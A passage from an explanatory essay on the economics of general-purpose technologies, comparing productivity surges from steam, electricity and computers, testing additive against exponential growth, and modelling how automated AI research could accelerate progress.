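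We can't tell from the evidence where in that range the truth lies, partly because it's unclear which changes to credit to electricity. Henry Ford's assembly line also arranged machines in the order of the work, and it spread rapidly in the 1920s because Ford openly explained how it worked. David and Wright treat it as a "tributary" of electrification, since electric wiring suited it better than drive shafts. Someone who regards the assembly line as a separate invention will give electricity less credit for the same factories.

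Bakker and colleagues prefer a broader explanation, that American firms were unusually good at adopting new methods of all kinds because of an educated workforce, spending on research and strong competition. In 1900 only 11 per cent of Americans aged 14 to 17 attended high school, compared with 68 per cent in 1938. These advantages help to explain why the United States outperformed Europe, but they explain less convincingly why manufacturing productivity stagnated in the 1910s and surged in the 1920s, since education, at least, improved gradually.

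### The record in other countries

If electricity reliably produces a surge in productivity growth, other industrial countries should have had one too. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, tested this by measuring electricity use per manufacturing worker in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. They found no general rise in productivity growth as electricity spread. They also found that the link between electricity use and output per worker in 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935 was moderate at best and often weak.

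David and Wright interpret the British and Japanese records more favourably. In British manufacturing, total factor productivity growth rose from 0.6 per cent a year before 1914 to 1.9 per cent in 1924–1937. Capital per unit of output fell in every industry group, as it did in nearly all American ones. Japanese manufacturing productivity grew by 2.2 per cent a year in 1908–1920, 4.3 per cent in 1920–1930 and 2.2 per cent in 1930–1938. Small motors let Japanese workshops mechanise without the high fixed costs of a steam engine. But in an older set of estimates for Japan, manufacturing productivity grew more slowly in the 1920s than in the years before and after.

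The two papers also differ on how far Britain had electrified. David and Wright conclude that by the end of the 1930s electric power had spread about as widely through British manufacturing as through American manufacturing. Ristuccia and Solomou find that the average American factory worker used around three times as much electricity as a European one for much of the period. Both could be right, because British factories could have adopted electric motors as widely as American ones while using much less electricity per worker. Price was probably one reason for the gap, since British manufacturers paid roughly 50 per cent more for electricity than American ones in 1935.

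By Ristuccia and Solomou's measure, the other four countries reached the American level of 1920 only in the mid-1930s. The American surge was just beginning in 1920. If the others had followed the same timetable, their surges would have come around the Second World War, after the period tested. A gradual effect would also be hard to detect in the British industry comparison, because it covers only five years of slump and recovery, when output per worker can change for many reasons.

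Still, these results make the American surge a poor basis for forecasting. Countries with access to the same motors had very different productivity growth, and we can't predict the size or date of a surge just from the spread of a general-purpose technology. Ristuccia and Solomou criticise the theory for emphasising how widely a technology spreads while neglecting how much it improves each use and how quickly people adopt it.

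### The most progressive decade

The historian Alexander Field places the peak later, arguing that the 1930s, which he measures from 1929 to 1941, were the most technologically progressive decade of the twentieth century despite the Depression. He originally estimated, according to Bakker and colleagues, that total factor productivity outside farming grew by 2.31 per cent a year. He later raised the estimate to 2.78 per cent because, he argued, the economy had not fully recovered by 1941 and idle equipment was holding measured productivity down.

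For that adjustment, Field compares unemployment of 9.9 per cent in 1941 with 3.8 per cent in 1948. He estimates that productivity rises by about 0.9 per cent for each percentage point that unemployment falls, and that full employment would therefore have raised productivity in 1941 by 5.6 per cent. Spread over twelve years, this adds nearly half a percentage point to annual growth. Bakker and colleagues object that his figures count people on government work programmes as unemployed. Excluding those workers lowers the 1941 rate to about 6 per cent and the adjustment to around 2 per cent. Bakker and colleagues would make no adjustment, because wages rose by more than 10 per cent that year, which suggests that employers were already short of workers.

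Their own estimate for the private economy, including farms, is 1.86 per cent a year, faster than in the 1920s but slower than in 1948–1960 (1.98 per cent) or 1960–1973 (2.21 per cent). The differences are small compared with the uncertainty about methods. In the published version of the study, *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy* (2019), they say only that their findings make Field's claim "unlikely".

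Electric factories were not the main source of growth in the 1930s. Manufacturing productivity grew half as fast as in the 1920s, and its growth no longer sped up more in industries that added more electric motors. Shops and wholesalers accounted for more than a quarter of the economy's productivity growth, helped by better transport and larger stores. Farming contributed about a ninth. Railways closed little-used track, while lorries nearly tripled their share of freight between cities.

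Bakker and colleagues found no sign across the whole economy that industries gained more if they invested more in electrical and transport equipment. Electricity may still deserve some of the credit, since shops and farms used it too, but the 1930s look more like a decade in which many technologies improved at once than one in which the gains from electricity kept compounding.

### A surge that ended

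Rebuilding factories can raise productivity quickly for a while, but not for ever. Suppose a factory with a motor on every machine is 50 per cent more productive than an old one, and that the share of such factories rises from a tenth to six tenths in ten years. Average productivity then rises by about 2.2 per cent a year. If the remaining four tenths convert over the next decade, it rises by about 1.4 per cent a year. After that, the conversion adds nothing to growth, although every factory keeps its higher productivity.

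Manufacturing followed roughly this course. Output per hour in 1937 was twice as high as in 1919, so the gains lasted, but growth slowed after the 1920s. In the figures that David and Wright use, total factor productivity growth rose from 0.2 per cent a year in 1909–1919 to 5.3 per cent in the 1920s, then fell to just under 2 per cent in 1929–1937. Of the 19 manufacturing industries in Bakker and colleagues' accounts, 18 sped up between the 1910s and the 1920s, and 15 slowed down afterwards.

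The Depression may have caused some of the slowdown, since firms with few customers had little reason to build new plants. But electrification also had less room to grow, because electric motors already supplied 78 per cent of factory power by 1929 and their share could rise by at most another 22 percentage points. After replacing its steam engines, a firm could still convert from group to unit drive or improve its layout, but it could not repeat the original switch.

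David and Wright regard the 1920s as the start of a period of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. Productivity growth in the whole private economy rose slowly from 1.6 per cent a year in the 1920s to 2.2 per cent in 1960–1973, then averaged about 0.5 per cent over the next sixteen years. Someone looking at the figures in 1973 might have concluded that growth was super-exponential. But even the rise before then is not evidence that technology was responding better to research, because research effort was growing rapidly at the same time.

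We can't calculate the returns to research, r, for electrification from any of these studies. They measure how productivity changed as motors spread, but not how many hours people spent improving generators, motors, machine tools and factory layouts. Much of the work on factory layout probably never appeared in a research budget.

### Whether electricity sped up invention

Electricity could help researchers but not replace them. Because a motor couldn't design a better motor, doubling the number of motors did not double the number of engineers.

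General Electric used its own motors to drive the machines at Schenectady, which created a feedback loop in production. If electric drive raised output there by 25 per cent with the same workers and equipment, labour and equipment costs per motor would fall by 20 per cent, and cheaper motors would encourage other factories to electrify. But this gain would not necessarily recur, because cheaper motors would not let General Electric repeat the initial rearrangement of its factory.

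The best evidence for acceleration comes from the electrical industries themselves. Bakker and colleagues estimate that productivity among makers of electrical machinery barely changed before 1919, then grew by 3.1 per cent a year in the 1920s and 4.7 per cent a year from 1929 to 1941. Few other manufacturing industries sped up in both periods. But the estimates cover only four periods, with growth around zero in the first two, which is too few to establish a lasting trend. Productivity in electric utilities improved rapidly for longer but did not accelerate steadily. It grew by 5.0, 7.6, 2.3 and 5.2 per cent a year in the four periods, and rose about eightfold altogether, compared with about 2.3-fold in manufacturing.

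If electricity had made research much easier, the benefits should have appeared early in industries that did a lot of it. Between the wars, industrial research was concentrated in chemicals, electrical machinery, rubber and petroleum. Chemical plants also had direct uses for electricity. David and Wright note that continuous chemical processes relied on electrical relays for control and often needed large amounts of purchased power. Yet all these industries except electrical machinery slowed sharply in the 1930s:

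| Industry | Productivity growth per year, 1909–1919 | 1919–1929 | 1929–1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | −1.1% | 6.8% | 2.1% |
| Petroleum and coal products | −1.5% | 7.8% | −1.1% |
| Rubber products | 6.5% | 7.0% | 1.5% |
| Electrical machinery | −0.1% | 3.1% | 4.7% |

This is only indirect evidence about invention. A chemist's discovery in 1935 might not have raised a factory's productivity until the 1940s, and the Depression affected these industries too. But the figures show no sign of a general, self-reinforcing acceleration in the fields where electricity and research were most closely connected.

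The economists Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas traced electricity's influence on later inventions by studying American patents from the 1920s and the later patents that cited them. They found that citations to electrical inventions came from a narrower range of fields than citations to other inventions, which is surprising for the standard example of a general-purpose technology. But American patents did not list citations until 1947, so the comparison leaves out most of the inventions that electricity inspired in its first decades. It also leaves out anyone who used electricity without citing a patent for it, such as a scientist who plugged in a furnace or a microscope.

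The United States did an exceptional amount of industrial research. Bakker and colleagues estimate that it spent about ten times as much as Britain in 1930, although its economy was only around four times as large. This could help explain why American industry advanced faster, even if each researcher achieved no more than before. Electricity may have encouraged the spending. Electrical and chemical products were becoming too complex for many independent inventors, while large firms had the money and expertise to set up laboratories.

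Bloom and colleagues found a long fall in American research productivity, which happened even though researchers had electric instruments throughout. Laboratories depended on electricity, so the fall would presumably have been much steeper without it.

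## Steam, computers and the long-run productivity record

The American surge of the 1920s is only one case, and higher wages and the assembly line make it hard to interpret. Steam power and computers also spread through much of the economy and improved for decades, so we can use them to check whether growth keeps accelerating after such a technology arrives. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated how much steam, electricity and computers each added to annual growth.

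### How to measure one technology's contribution

Growth accounting divides the growth of output among its sources. A technology such as the steam engine can add to growth in three ways:

- Firms use more engines. This contribution is the share of national income that goes to the engines' owners, multiplied by the growth of engine power per worker.
- Steam power gets cheaper to supply. This contribution is steam power's share of output, multiplied by the growth of productivity in supplying it.
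- Users find better ways of working around the engine, as American factories did when they rearranged their machines around electric motors. Economists call these gains spillovers, and they are much harder to measure.

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, worked out the first two for Britain. Between 1870 and 1910, the owners of stationary steam engines received about 2.2 per cent of national income, and steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year. Multiplying these percentages gives 0.09 percentage points of growth a year. Over the same period, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0, after adjusting for inflation. British industry had 9.7 million steam horsepower by the end of the period, so it saved about £38 million a year, or 1.8 per cent of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that adds 0.05 points a year, for a total of 0.14.

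Steam's contribution to growth depended as much on its share of the economy as on its rate of improvement. Between 1760 and 1800, horsepower per worker grew slightly faster, at 4.3 per cent a year, but engine owners received only 0.1 per cent of income. Investment in steam engines therefore contributed 0.004 percentage points a year to growth, about a twentieth of what it did a century later. So a technology can contribute more and more to growth for decades without improving any faster. This acceleration has to stop once the technology's share of the economy stops rising.

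Without steam, mill owners would have built more water wheels, so these estimates don't measure how much slower growth would have been. Crafts cites an estimate by the historian Nick von Tunzelmann that British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 per cent lower if James Watt had not invented his improved engine.

### Three technologies compared

The table combines Crafts's figures for steam with the figures for electricity and computers in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts 2001). "Computers" includes software and communications equipment. The steam figures measure equipment per worker and the others measure total equipment, but this makes little difference.

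| Technology | Period | Contribution to growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| | 1919–1929 | 0.98 |
| Computers, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.69 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.79 |
| | 1996–2000 | 1.86 |

Steam contributed almost nothing to growth during most of the industrial revolution. Watt patented his engine in 1769, but in 1830 steam still supplied no more power than water did. Early engines burned too much coal. The type before Watt's used about 30 pounds per horsepower-hour, and Watt's used 12.5. High-pressure engines used less, but they did not become worthwhile for textile mills until boilers improved in the 1840s. Their coal use was down to 5 pounds per horsepower-hour by the mid-nineteenth century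 and 2 pounds by the early twentieth.

Railways provided about two thirds of steam's contribution at its peak. Once Britain had built most of its network, the railways' contribution fell from 0.26 percentage points a year to 0.07. Stationary engines contributed slightly more than before, but not enough to make up the difference.

Steam's peak came 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent. Electricity's came about 40 years after the first commercial power stations, and the highest figure for computers came about 25 years after Intel introduced the microprocessor in 1971. The delays seem to be getting shorter, but they depend on the starting date. Counting from the first electronic computers of the 1940s would double the delay for computers.

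The comparison between electricity and computers depends on spillovers, which make up about 0.7 of electricity's 0.98 points in the 1920s. Crafts took the 0.7 figure from an early version of David and Wright's research. He later worked on the study by Bakker and colleagues, which puts the spillovers to factories at only 0.16 points. Using 0.16 would reduce electricity's contribution to about 0.44 points, less than computers contributed even in the 1970s and 1980s.

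Better statistics also raise the measured contribution of computers. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, so a machine that costs the same as last year's but runs twice as fast counts as a large price cut. Nobody has made such an adjustment for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts estimates that the adjustment adds a little under 0.2 points to the computer figures before 1995. Without it, the computer figure for those years would be about the same as his original figure for electricity between 1899 and 1929. Steam's contribution is much smaller with or without the adjustment. Even if steam had caused all the productivity growth in cotton, wool and iron between 1780 and 1860, that would add only 0.22 points a year.

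### The computer surge

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Crafts thinks the real puzzle is why economists expected more so soon. Computers were already contributing more than steam ever had, but they were still a small part of the economy.

The gains became obvious soon afterwards. Output per hour in American business outside farming grew by 1.5 per cent a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 2.4 per cent a year from 1996 to 2001, but the surge ended around 2004. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) report in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* that output per hour grew by 0.8 per cent a year from 2012 to 2017, a rate they call historically low.

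Growth in the wider economy fell back even though computer chips, a core technology with an r of about 5, kept improving at their old pace until at least 2014 and their users had decades to invent uses for them.

Bontadini and colleagues expect AI to affect growth sooner than earlier technologies did because it starts from a larger base. Steam engine production did not reach 4 per cent of GDP until the 1860s, about a century after the technology arrived. Software already accounts for about that share in some countries, so AI that makes software developers more productive can affect the whole economy quickly. In their central estimate, AI eventually adds as much as 1 percentage point a year to the growth of output per hour in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe.

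One point a year would be well above steam's peak but below what computers contributed in the late 1990s. Growth would be faster but would not keep accelerating. Bontadini and colleagues argue that the effect is already visible, because software accounts for half of the growth in American output per hour between 2017 and 2024. But that share includes all software, and the period starts five years before ChatGPT's release, so most of the contribution probably has little to do with generative AI.

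### Dating the electric and computer eras

Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, compared the two eras using many more measures. They start each era when the technology reaches a 1 per cent share in the median industry, which was 1894 for electricity (as a share of horsepower) and 1971 for computers (as a share of the capital stock). They end the electric era around 1930, when adoption levelled off. Computers were still spreading when they wrote.

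Productivity grew slowly at the start of both eras, and the slowdown was worse in the computer era. In both, US patents per person surged (in 1900–1930 and after 1977), and more new companies joined the stock market. Patent laws also changed, but trademark registrations, which those laws don't affect, followed much the same pattern.

Electricity spread faster and more evenly than computers. By 1929 nearly 70 per cent of American households had it, and branches of manufacturing adopted it at around the same time. By 1975 computers made up more than 5 per cent of the capital stock in a few industries, but other industries hardly used them until after 1985.

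But computers improved far more. The price of electricity relative to other consumer prices fell by a factor of about 10 during the twentieth century, while the relative price of computing fell by a factor of about 10,000 in four decades. The electricity figure leaves out improvements in motors and appliances, but these could hardly close a thousandfold gap.

Jovanovic and Rousseau were optimistic because computers were improving fast. In earlier work they had argued that growth would be faster in the first half of the twenty-first century than in the 1950s and 1960s. So far it has been much slower. Total factor productivity in American business grew by 0.4 per cent a year in 2012–2017 and 0.9 per cent in 2017–2024, according to Bontadini and colleagues, compared with about 2 per cent in the 1950s and 1960s. The prediction could still come true by 2050, but its failure so far is a reason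 not to judge a technology's effect on growth by how quickly it improves.

### Growth in constant steps

Slower growth followed each surge in this record. Most economists describe the slower periods as disappointments because they assume productivity normally grows by a constant percentage. The economist Thomas Philippon argues instead, in *Additive Growth* (2023), that total factor productivity normally grows by a constant amount.

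If American productivity in 1947 is set at 1, then in Philippon's account it has risen by about 0.025 every year since. At first that was growth of 2.5 per cent. After 40 years productivity had doubled, so the same 0.025 was only 1.25 per cent, and after 60 years it was 1 per cent. On this view American productivity growth has not really slowed since the war, because the yearly increase is as large as ever in absolute terms.

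Philippon tested whether productivity grows by a constant amount or a constant percentage each year by using past data to forecast it ten years ahead under each assumption. The typical error was about 4.7 per cent of average productivity for constant amounts and 6.4 per cent for constant percentages. Twenty years ahead, the errors were 6.9 and 11.2 per cent.

Luck could produce such a result, so he simulated 5,000 postwar histories in which growth was exponential, with random good and bad years. Constant steps did better by a similar margin in only about 2 per cent of them. Among the simulated histories in which growth happened to slow, as it did in reality, the figure was about 4 per cent.

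When total factor productivity rises by a constant amount each year, living standards rise by increasing amounts, because better technology also makes it worthwhile to give each worker more equipment. If equipment and buildings earn a third of income, a standard assumption, doubling total factor productivity eventually raises output per hour about 2.8-fold. The yearly gains in output per hour still shrink as percentages.

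The forum post *Report likelihood ratios* criticised the original 2022 version of Philippon's paper for leaving out the most direct comparison of the two theories, which is how probable each makes the data. A commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth* added that exponential growth fits longer periods better, and that the result for recent decades may depend on how each theory treats random fluctuations. One theory assumes the fluctuations stay the same size in absolute terms, while the other assumes they grow with productivity.

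In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) compare how well two theories, growth by constant steps and growth by constant percentages, predict American productivity. They use data from 1890 to 2022, leaving out 1942–1946 because of the war. For each year, they estimate the trend from the data up to then and calculate how likely each theory makes every possible level of productivity ten years later. A theory scores well if it gave a high probability to the actual level. If constant steps made that level twice as likely as constant percentages did, the odds in favour of constant steps would ordinarily double.

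Jones and colleagues made the test cautious by giving exponential growth a 90 per cent probability at the start and weakening each piece of evidence, so that odds of 16 to 1 counted only as 2 to 1. The data remained inconclusive until about 1970. After that, the probability of growth in constant steps rose close to 100 per cent, apart from a short dip in the 2000s after the computer surge.

They also ran a simpler test that leaves out the size of random fluctuations and measures only how far each forecast was from the truth. The average squared error was 0.068 for constant steps and 0.158 for constant percentages. This largely answers the worry about fluctuations, at least for the twentieth century.

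Constant steps also gave better forecasts in 22 of the 23 countries in the paper. The text lists Ireland as the exception, but the table of errors has Greece, so there is probably a labelling mistake. Productivity in South Korea and Taiwan followed nearly straight lines even during their economic "miracles". The result for China was unclear, because growth there changed abruptly around 1980.

Jones and colleagues call constant steps a useful approximation and say they can't rule out a curve that bends upwards more gently than an exponential. The abstract of a later version of their paper describes American growth as "conditionally additive", which presumably means additive as long as the step size stays the same.

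### What made the steps larger

The yearly step has changed in size over time. With American productivity set at 1 in 1890, Jones and colleagues estimate a step of about 0.02 before the 1930s. It rose to about 0.07 by 1950 and has fluctuated around that value since. Using British income per person back to 1500, Philippon finds two earlier increases in the step, around 1650 and 1830. He links the increases to industrial revolutions and general-purpose technologies, and the one around 1930 to electricity.

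If he is right, each of these technologies raised the step once, so the percentage growth rate jumped and then drifted down as the same step became a smaller share of a larger total. Productivity is now about 8.3 on the 1890 scale, so a yearly step of 0.07 is growth of about 0.8 per cent. If a new technology tripled the step to 0.21, growth would jump to 2.5 per cent a year. Productivity would then double in about 40 years, by which time growth would have fallen to about 1.25 per cent.

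The link between the breaks and particular technologies is weak, however. In Crafts's figures, British total factor productivity growth rose by 0.45 percentage points after 1831. Cheaper steam power and more efficient railways contributed 0.04 points a year in the first two decades and 0.20 in the next two, so they explain less than half of the increase even at their peak. The break around 1650 came long before useful steam engines. Electric factories were not the main source of growth in the decade after the 1930 break.

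In *Is growth linear, not exponential?* (The Roots of Progress), Jason Crawford finds the evidence for the twentieth century convincing but raises other problems. Philippon briefly suggests that breaks occur at random, with a constant chance of 0.5 to 1 per cent each year, which would put them 100 to 200 years apart on average. Crawford objects that growth has sped up so much over the very long run that breaks should come closer together and get larger. He also points out that Philippon has no theory of how large each jump will be. The gaps so far are about 180 and 100 years, which fits Crawford's suggestion, but two gaps are too few to establish a trend. An earlier abstract by Philippon dates the first break to the late 1600s, which would make the gaps more equal.

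Crawford's last question is why computers caused no break in the productivity trend. They may still cause one, since electricity's break came about half a century after the first power stations. But the microprocessor is now 55 years old. If computers could improve as much as they did without changing the yearly increase in productivity, another widely used technology might do the same.

### Constant steps and the returns to research

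In the idea production function, the absolute yearly increase in technology is θ × E^λ × A^(1−β). With constant research effort E, that increase would stay the same size only if β were exactly 1. Jones and colleagues say their results suggest that β is roughly 1. If λ were also 1, technology would then rise in proportion to accumulated effort.

That would be right only if research effort had been constant. At the growth rate Bloom and colleagues estimate, American research effort rose about 15-fold between 1950 and 2015, while the yearly gain in productivity didn't grow.

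The same figures give a rough estimate of r. Productivity on the 1890 scale rose from about 3.0 in 1950 to 7.6 in 2015, or 1.3 doublings. If accumulated effort also rose 15-fold, it doubled 3.9 times, so r is about 0.34 (1.3 divided by 3.9). This is close to the earlier estimate of 0.3 and far below 1. Jones and colleagues warn that official research spending misses much innovation, but r would reach 1 only if the missing part had shrunk a great deal since 1950.

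Constant steps also weaken one argument for subsidising research. In exponential models, each discovery makes all later discoveries bigger, and the original inventor isn't paid for that. Philippon notes that this benefit to future researchers is smaller if new ideas simply add to the stock of knowledge. The same pattern weakens the claim that progress builds on itself, because in these data old knowledge remains useful but has not made the next year's advance any larger.

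### Ten thousand years of acceleration

Over a much longer period, growth has sped up. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about advanced AI, puts world economic growth at about 3 per cent a year in recent decades, about 1 per cent around 1800 and less than 0.1 per cent in the distant past. These figures include population growth, so living standards rose more slowly, but the growth rate has risen far too much to fit exponential growth at a constant rate.

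In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer explained the long-run acceleration of population growth with a feedback loop in which a larger population invents more, and better farming feeds a larger population. If the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people, the growth rate of the population should be too.

The record roughly fits a population growth rate proportional to population size. If the fit were exact, the doubling from 3.2 billion people would have taken a sixteenth as long as the 1,100-year doubling from 200 million, or about 70 years. It took about 40.

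Kremer also used a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated groups of people who then had little or no contact for about ten thousand years. By 1500 the largest region, made up of Europe, Asia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. This is what one would expect if more people produce more ideas, but four or five regions that also differed in climate, crops and animals are weak evidence.

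The loop can produce acceleration even if r is well below 1. Suppose food output is proportional to A × (number of farmers)^(2/3), because land is fixed and extra farmers have less of it to work with. Food per person is then proportional to A ÷ (number of farmers)^(1/3). If population grows until food per person falls back to the minimum people need, population rises with the cube of A. Doubling technology therefore multiplies both the population and the number of potential inventors by eight.

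With effort proportional to A³, growth accelerates whenever 3 × λ exceeds β, which means whenever r exceeds one third. The estimates for the modern American economy are right around that threshold. So the long acceleration and the low modern r don't contradict each other. In the past, every improvement in technology greatly increased research effort, which made up for ideas getting harder to find. (It is also why Davidson and colleagues can describe the historical r as above 1. They measure technology by the number of people it supports, and this makes r three times as large in this example.)

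### Why the loop broke

A curve whose growth rate rises in proportion to its level reaches infinity on a definite date. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and calculated that population would reach infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the world's population is a little over 8 billion.

Their curve fitted the past well and continued to fit for some years after they published it. It failed because people in industrial countries chose to have fewer children as they grew richer, whereas in poor farming societies better technology had led to more surviving children. World population growth peaked at just over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent. Better technology no longer brings a matching increase in the number of possible inventors.

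Research effort also kept growing because a larger share of people went into research. Planned Obsolescence estimates that about 20 million people now work in research and development, perhaps a thousand times as many as 2,000 years ago. Population has grown about 30-fold since then, and the share of people doing research has also grown about 30-fold, thanks to schools, universities and investors willing to pay for inventions. Planned Obsolescence acknowledges that the thousandfold figure is a guess, partly because ancient farmers and craftsmen who improved their own methods don't appear in any count of researchers. But the share of people in research can't keep rising forever. Those who expect AI to restart the old acceleration see AI as a replacement for population growth.

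The researcher David Roodman fitted a more flexible curve, which allowed for random shocks, to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. It still heads towards infinity, most likely around the middle of this century. This result is not reliable as a literal forecast, because the model is fitted mostly to centuries in which wealth produced more people, and it projects that relationship forward even though it has ended. Growth over the last 50 years has not followed the curve upwards either. Planned Obsolescence notes that computers and the internet arrived and growth "if anything got slower".

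### How good the ancient data are

These curves also depend on figures that are partly guesses. Estimates collected by the US Census Bureau put world population at about 170 to 400 million in AD 1 and about 250 to 350 million in AD 1000, so it may have doubled over that millennium or shrunk by more than a third. Estimates of ancient output are no more certain, since historians often get them by multiplying a population figure by an assumed income close to subsistence.

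Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2020 that such data can't show whether growth rose smoothly or stayed roughly steady for thousands of years and then jumped, once with farming and again with industry. Both accounts end with a modern growth rate far above the ancient one. A smooth rise driven by a feedback loop suggests that more research effort would bring back the acceleration, whereas separate jumps give us little basis for predicting when the next will come or how large it will be.

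Growth has accelerated over the long run, even allowing for the uncertainty in the ancient figures. No plausible revision would put ancient growth at 3 per cent a year, since an economy growing at that rate doubles about every 23 years and would grow more than a trillionfold in a thousand years. But the uncertainty makes the exact shape of the curve, and any date at which it reaches infinity, nearly worthless as evidence.

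### How long a record is needed

A decade or two of data can show a surge like those of the 1920s and late 1990s, but not whether it will last. The ninety years since 1930 cover the main spread of electricity and several decades of computing. In that period, progress responded less than proportionally to research, but people did all the research, and better technology didn't greatly increase their number. Only the record of several thousand years includes strong feedback from technology to research effort. That record makes such feedback a credible cause of acceleration, though the data are too poor to show how strong it was.

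Philippon gives a simple calculation of how long it would take to tell linear from exponential growth. Suppose productivity starts at 1, initially grows by 2 per cent a year and fluctuates randomly by about 1 per cent. After ten years, linear growth would take it to 1.20 and exponential growth to 1.22. That gap is only about twice the usual fluctuation, so telling them apart would take at least a decade, even if the initial trend were known exactly. In practice, the American data did not favour either theory until about 1970. If growth started at 10 per cent a year, the same gap would open within two years.

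## When AI speeds up its own research

Each turn of the old farming loop took generations, because new inventors had to be born and grow up. A similar loop could run much faster with AI. If engineers find an algorithm that does the same work with half the computing, the computers they already own can run twice as many AI researchers, which can then look for the next improvement. Ord traces the idea to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine smarter than any person could design even better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion".

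Suppose again that AI does all the research with a fixed stock of computing, c, and that A is the amount of research that a unit of computing delivers. The absolute increase in A per unit of time, dA/dt, is then

dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

In this closed loop, as before, growth accelerates if r is above 1.

Ord also uses r, but for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, then λ/β is 2 while Ord's r is 1.25. Both pass 1 at the same point, but otherwise the numbers aren't comparable.

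### A few rounds of the loop

Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months. The AI workforce is now twice as large, but the next doubling takes 2^β times as much work. If r is 1, that is twice the work, so the larger workforce needs another 12 months. The next doubling takes 2.7 times the work and 16 months if r is 0.7, and 1.7 times the work and about 10 months if r is 1.3.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
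|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 16 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| Third | 22 months | 12 months | 8.7 months |
| Fourth | 29 months | 12 months | 7.4 months |
| Fifth | 39 months | 12 months | 6.3 months |
| Ten doublings (a thousandfold rise) | 53 years | 10 years | 5.4 years |

Ideas get harder to find in all three columns. In the last one, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

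λ affects how quickly progress speeds up or slows down. If r is still 1.3 but λ is only 0.2, the average in Sequeira and Neves's meta-analysis, each doubling takes just 3 per cent less time than the one before. Ten doublings then take 8.7 years, not much less than the 10 years at an r of 1. So an r somewhat above 1 could produce an acceleration too gentle for anyone to notice for years.

The loop would probably start from a faster pace than today's, because full automation would add a huge number of researchers at once. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate the number at 20 million, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models. OpenAI's computers can generate roughly ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 on a research task that would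 take a person a working day.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, suggests that automation might cut the doubling time of AI software from about six months to one or two. If research effort rose a thousandfold, this three- to sixfold speedup would be modest, implying that λ, the exponent on research effort, is only about 0.16 to 0.26.

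Progress could also be rapid for a while even if r were below 1. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took one month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. Forethought compares this, very roughly, with the current yearly improvement of the best AI systems, which includes gains from better and more plentiful chips.

### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

In the right-hand column of the table, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them would take only 81 months. Taken literally, the equation makes A infinite by then. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, since some limit that the model leaves out would stop the growth first.

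He also shows that growth can keep accelerating without heading for infinity on a particular date. His example is

dA/dt = A × log(A)

Here the percentage growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of A, so it rises without limit, but slowly enough that A stays finite at every date. If A squares every year, for example, its growth rate doubles every year, and a level of 10 becomes 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. Ord thinks an equation of this kind could apply if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew, perhaps through learning from the others. He admits that a real process could easily depart from it if researchers crowded each other or ideas became harder to find.

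Ord's more general argument is that improvement comes in rounds, because developers have to design, train and start using a new system before it can help build its successor. He calls the length of one round the "generation time". If every round must take at least a day, only a finite number of rounds fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite however large the improvements are.

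For progress to reach infinity in a finite time, the length of each round would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in which AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the rounds instead took 12 months, 6 months, 4 months, 3 months and so on (12 months divided by the number of the round), they would still shrink towards zero, but too slowly. A hundred rounds would take 5.2 years, a thousand would take 7.5, and the total would keep rising without limit.

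Real rounds are unlikely to shrink that far. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. If three months were the minimum, and each round doubled A, the doublings in the right-hand column would stop getting shorter after the tenth. A would then grow 16-fold a year, which is extremely fast but no faster than exponential. But better algorithms could also shorten training. In Forethought's example, developers who make training 30 times as efficient could use part of the gain to train a model ten times larger and the rest to finish in a third of the time.

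Ord considers it quite plausible that AI progress would begin at its human-driven exponential rate, speed up as machines took over the work, settle at a faster exponential rate and then level off near some limit. He adds that the speed-up alone could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress even if research never accelerated again.

### Estimates for AI software

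Researchers can estimate r for AI software before AI takes over the research, much as they do for chips or crops. Forethought collects such estimates, most of them from Epoch AI. The table also includes a later estimate for language models, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published through Epoch AI in 2025.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed limits) | 1.1 |
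| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Language models | 1.9 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

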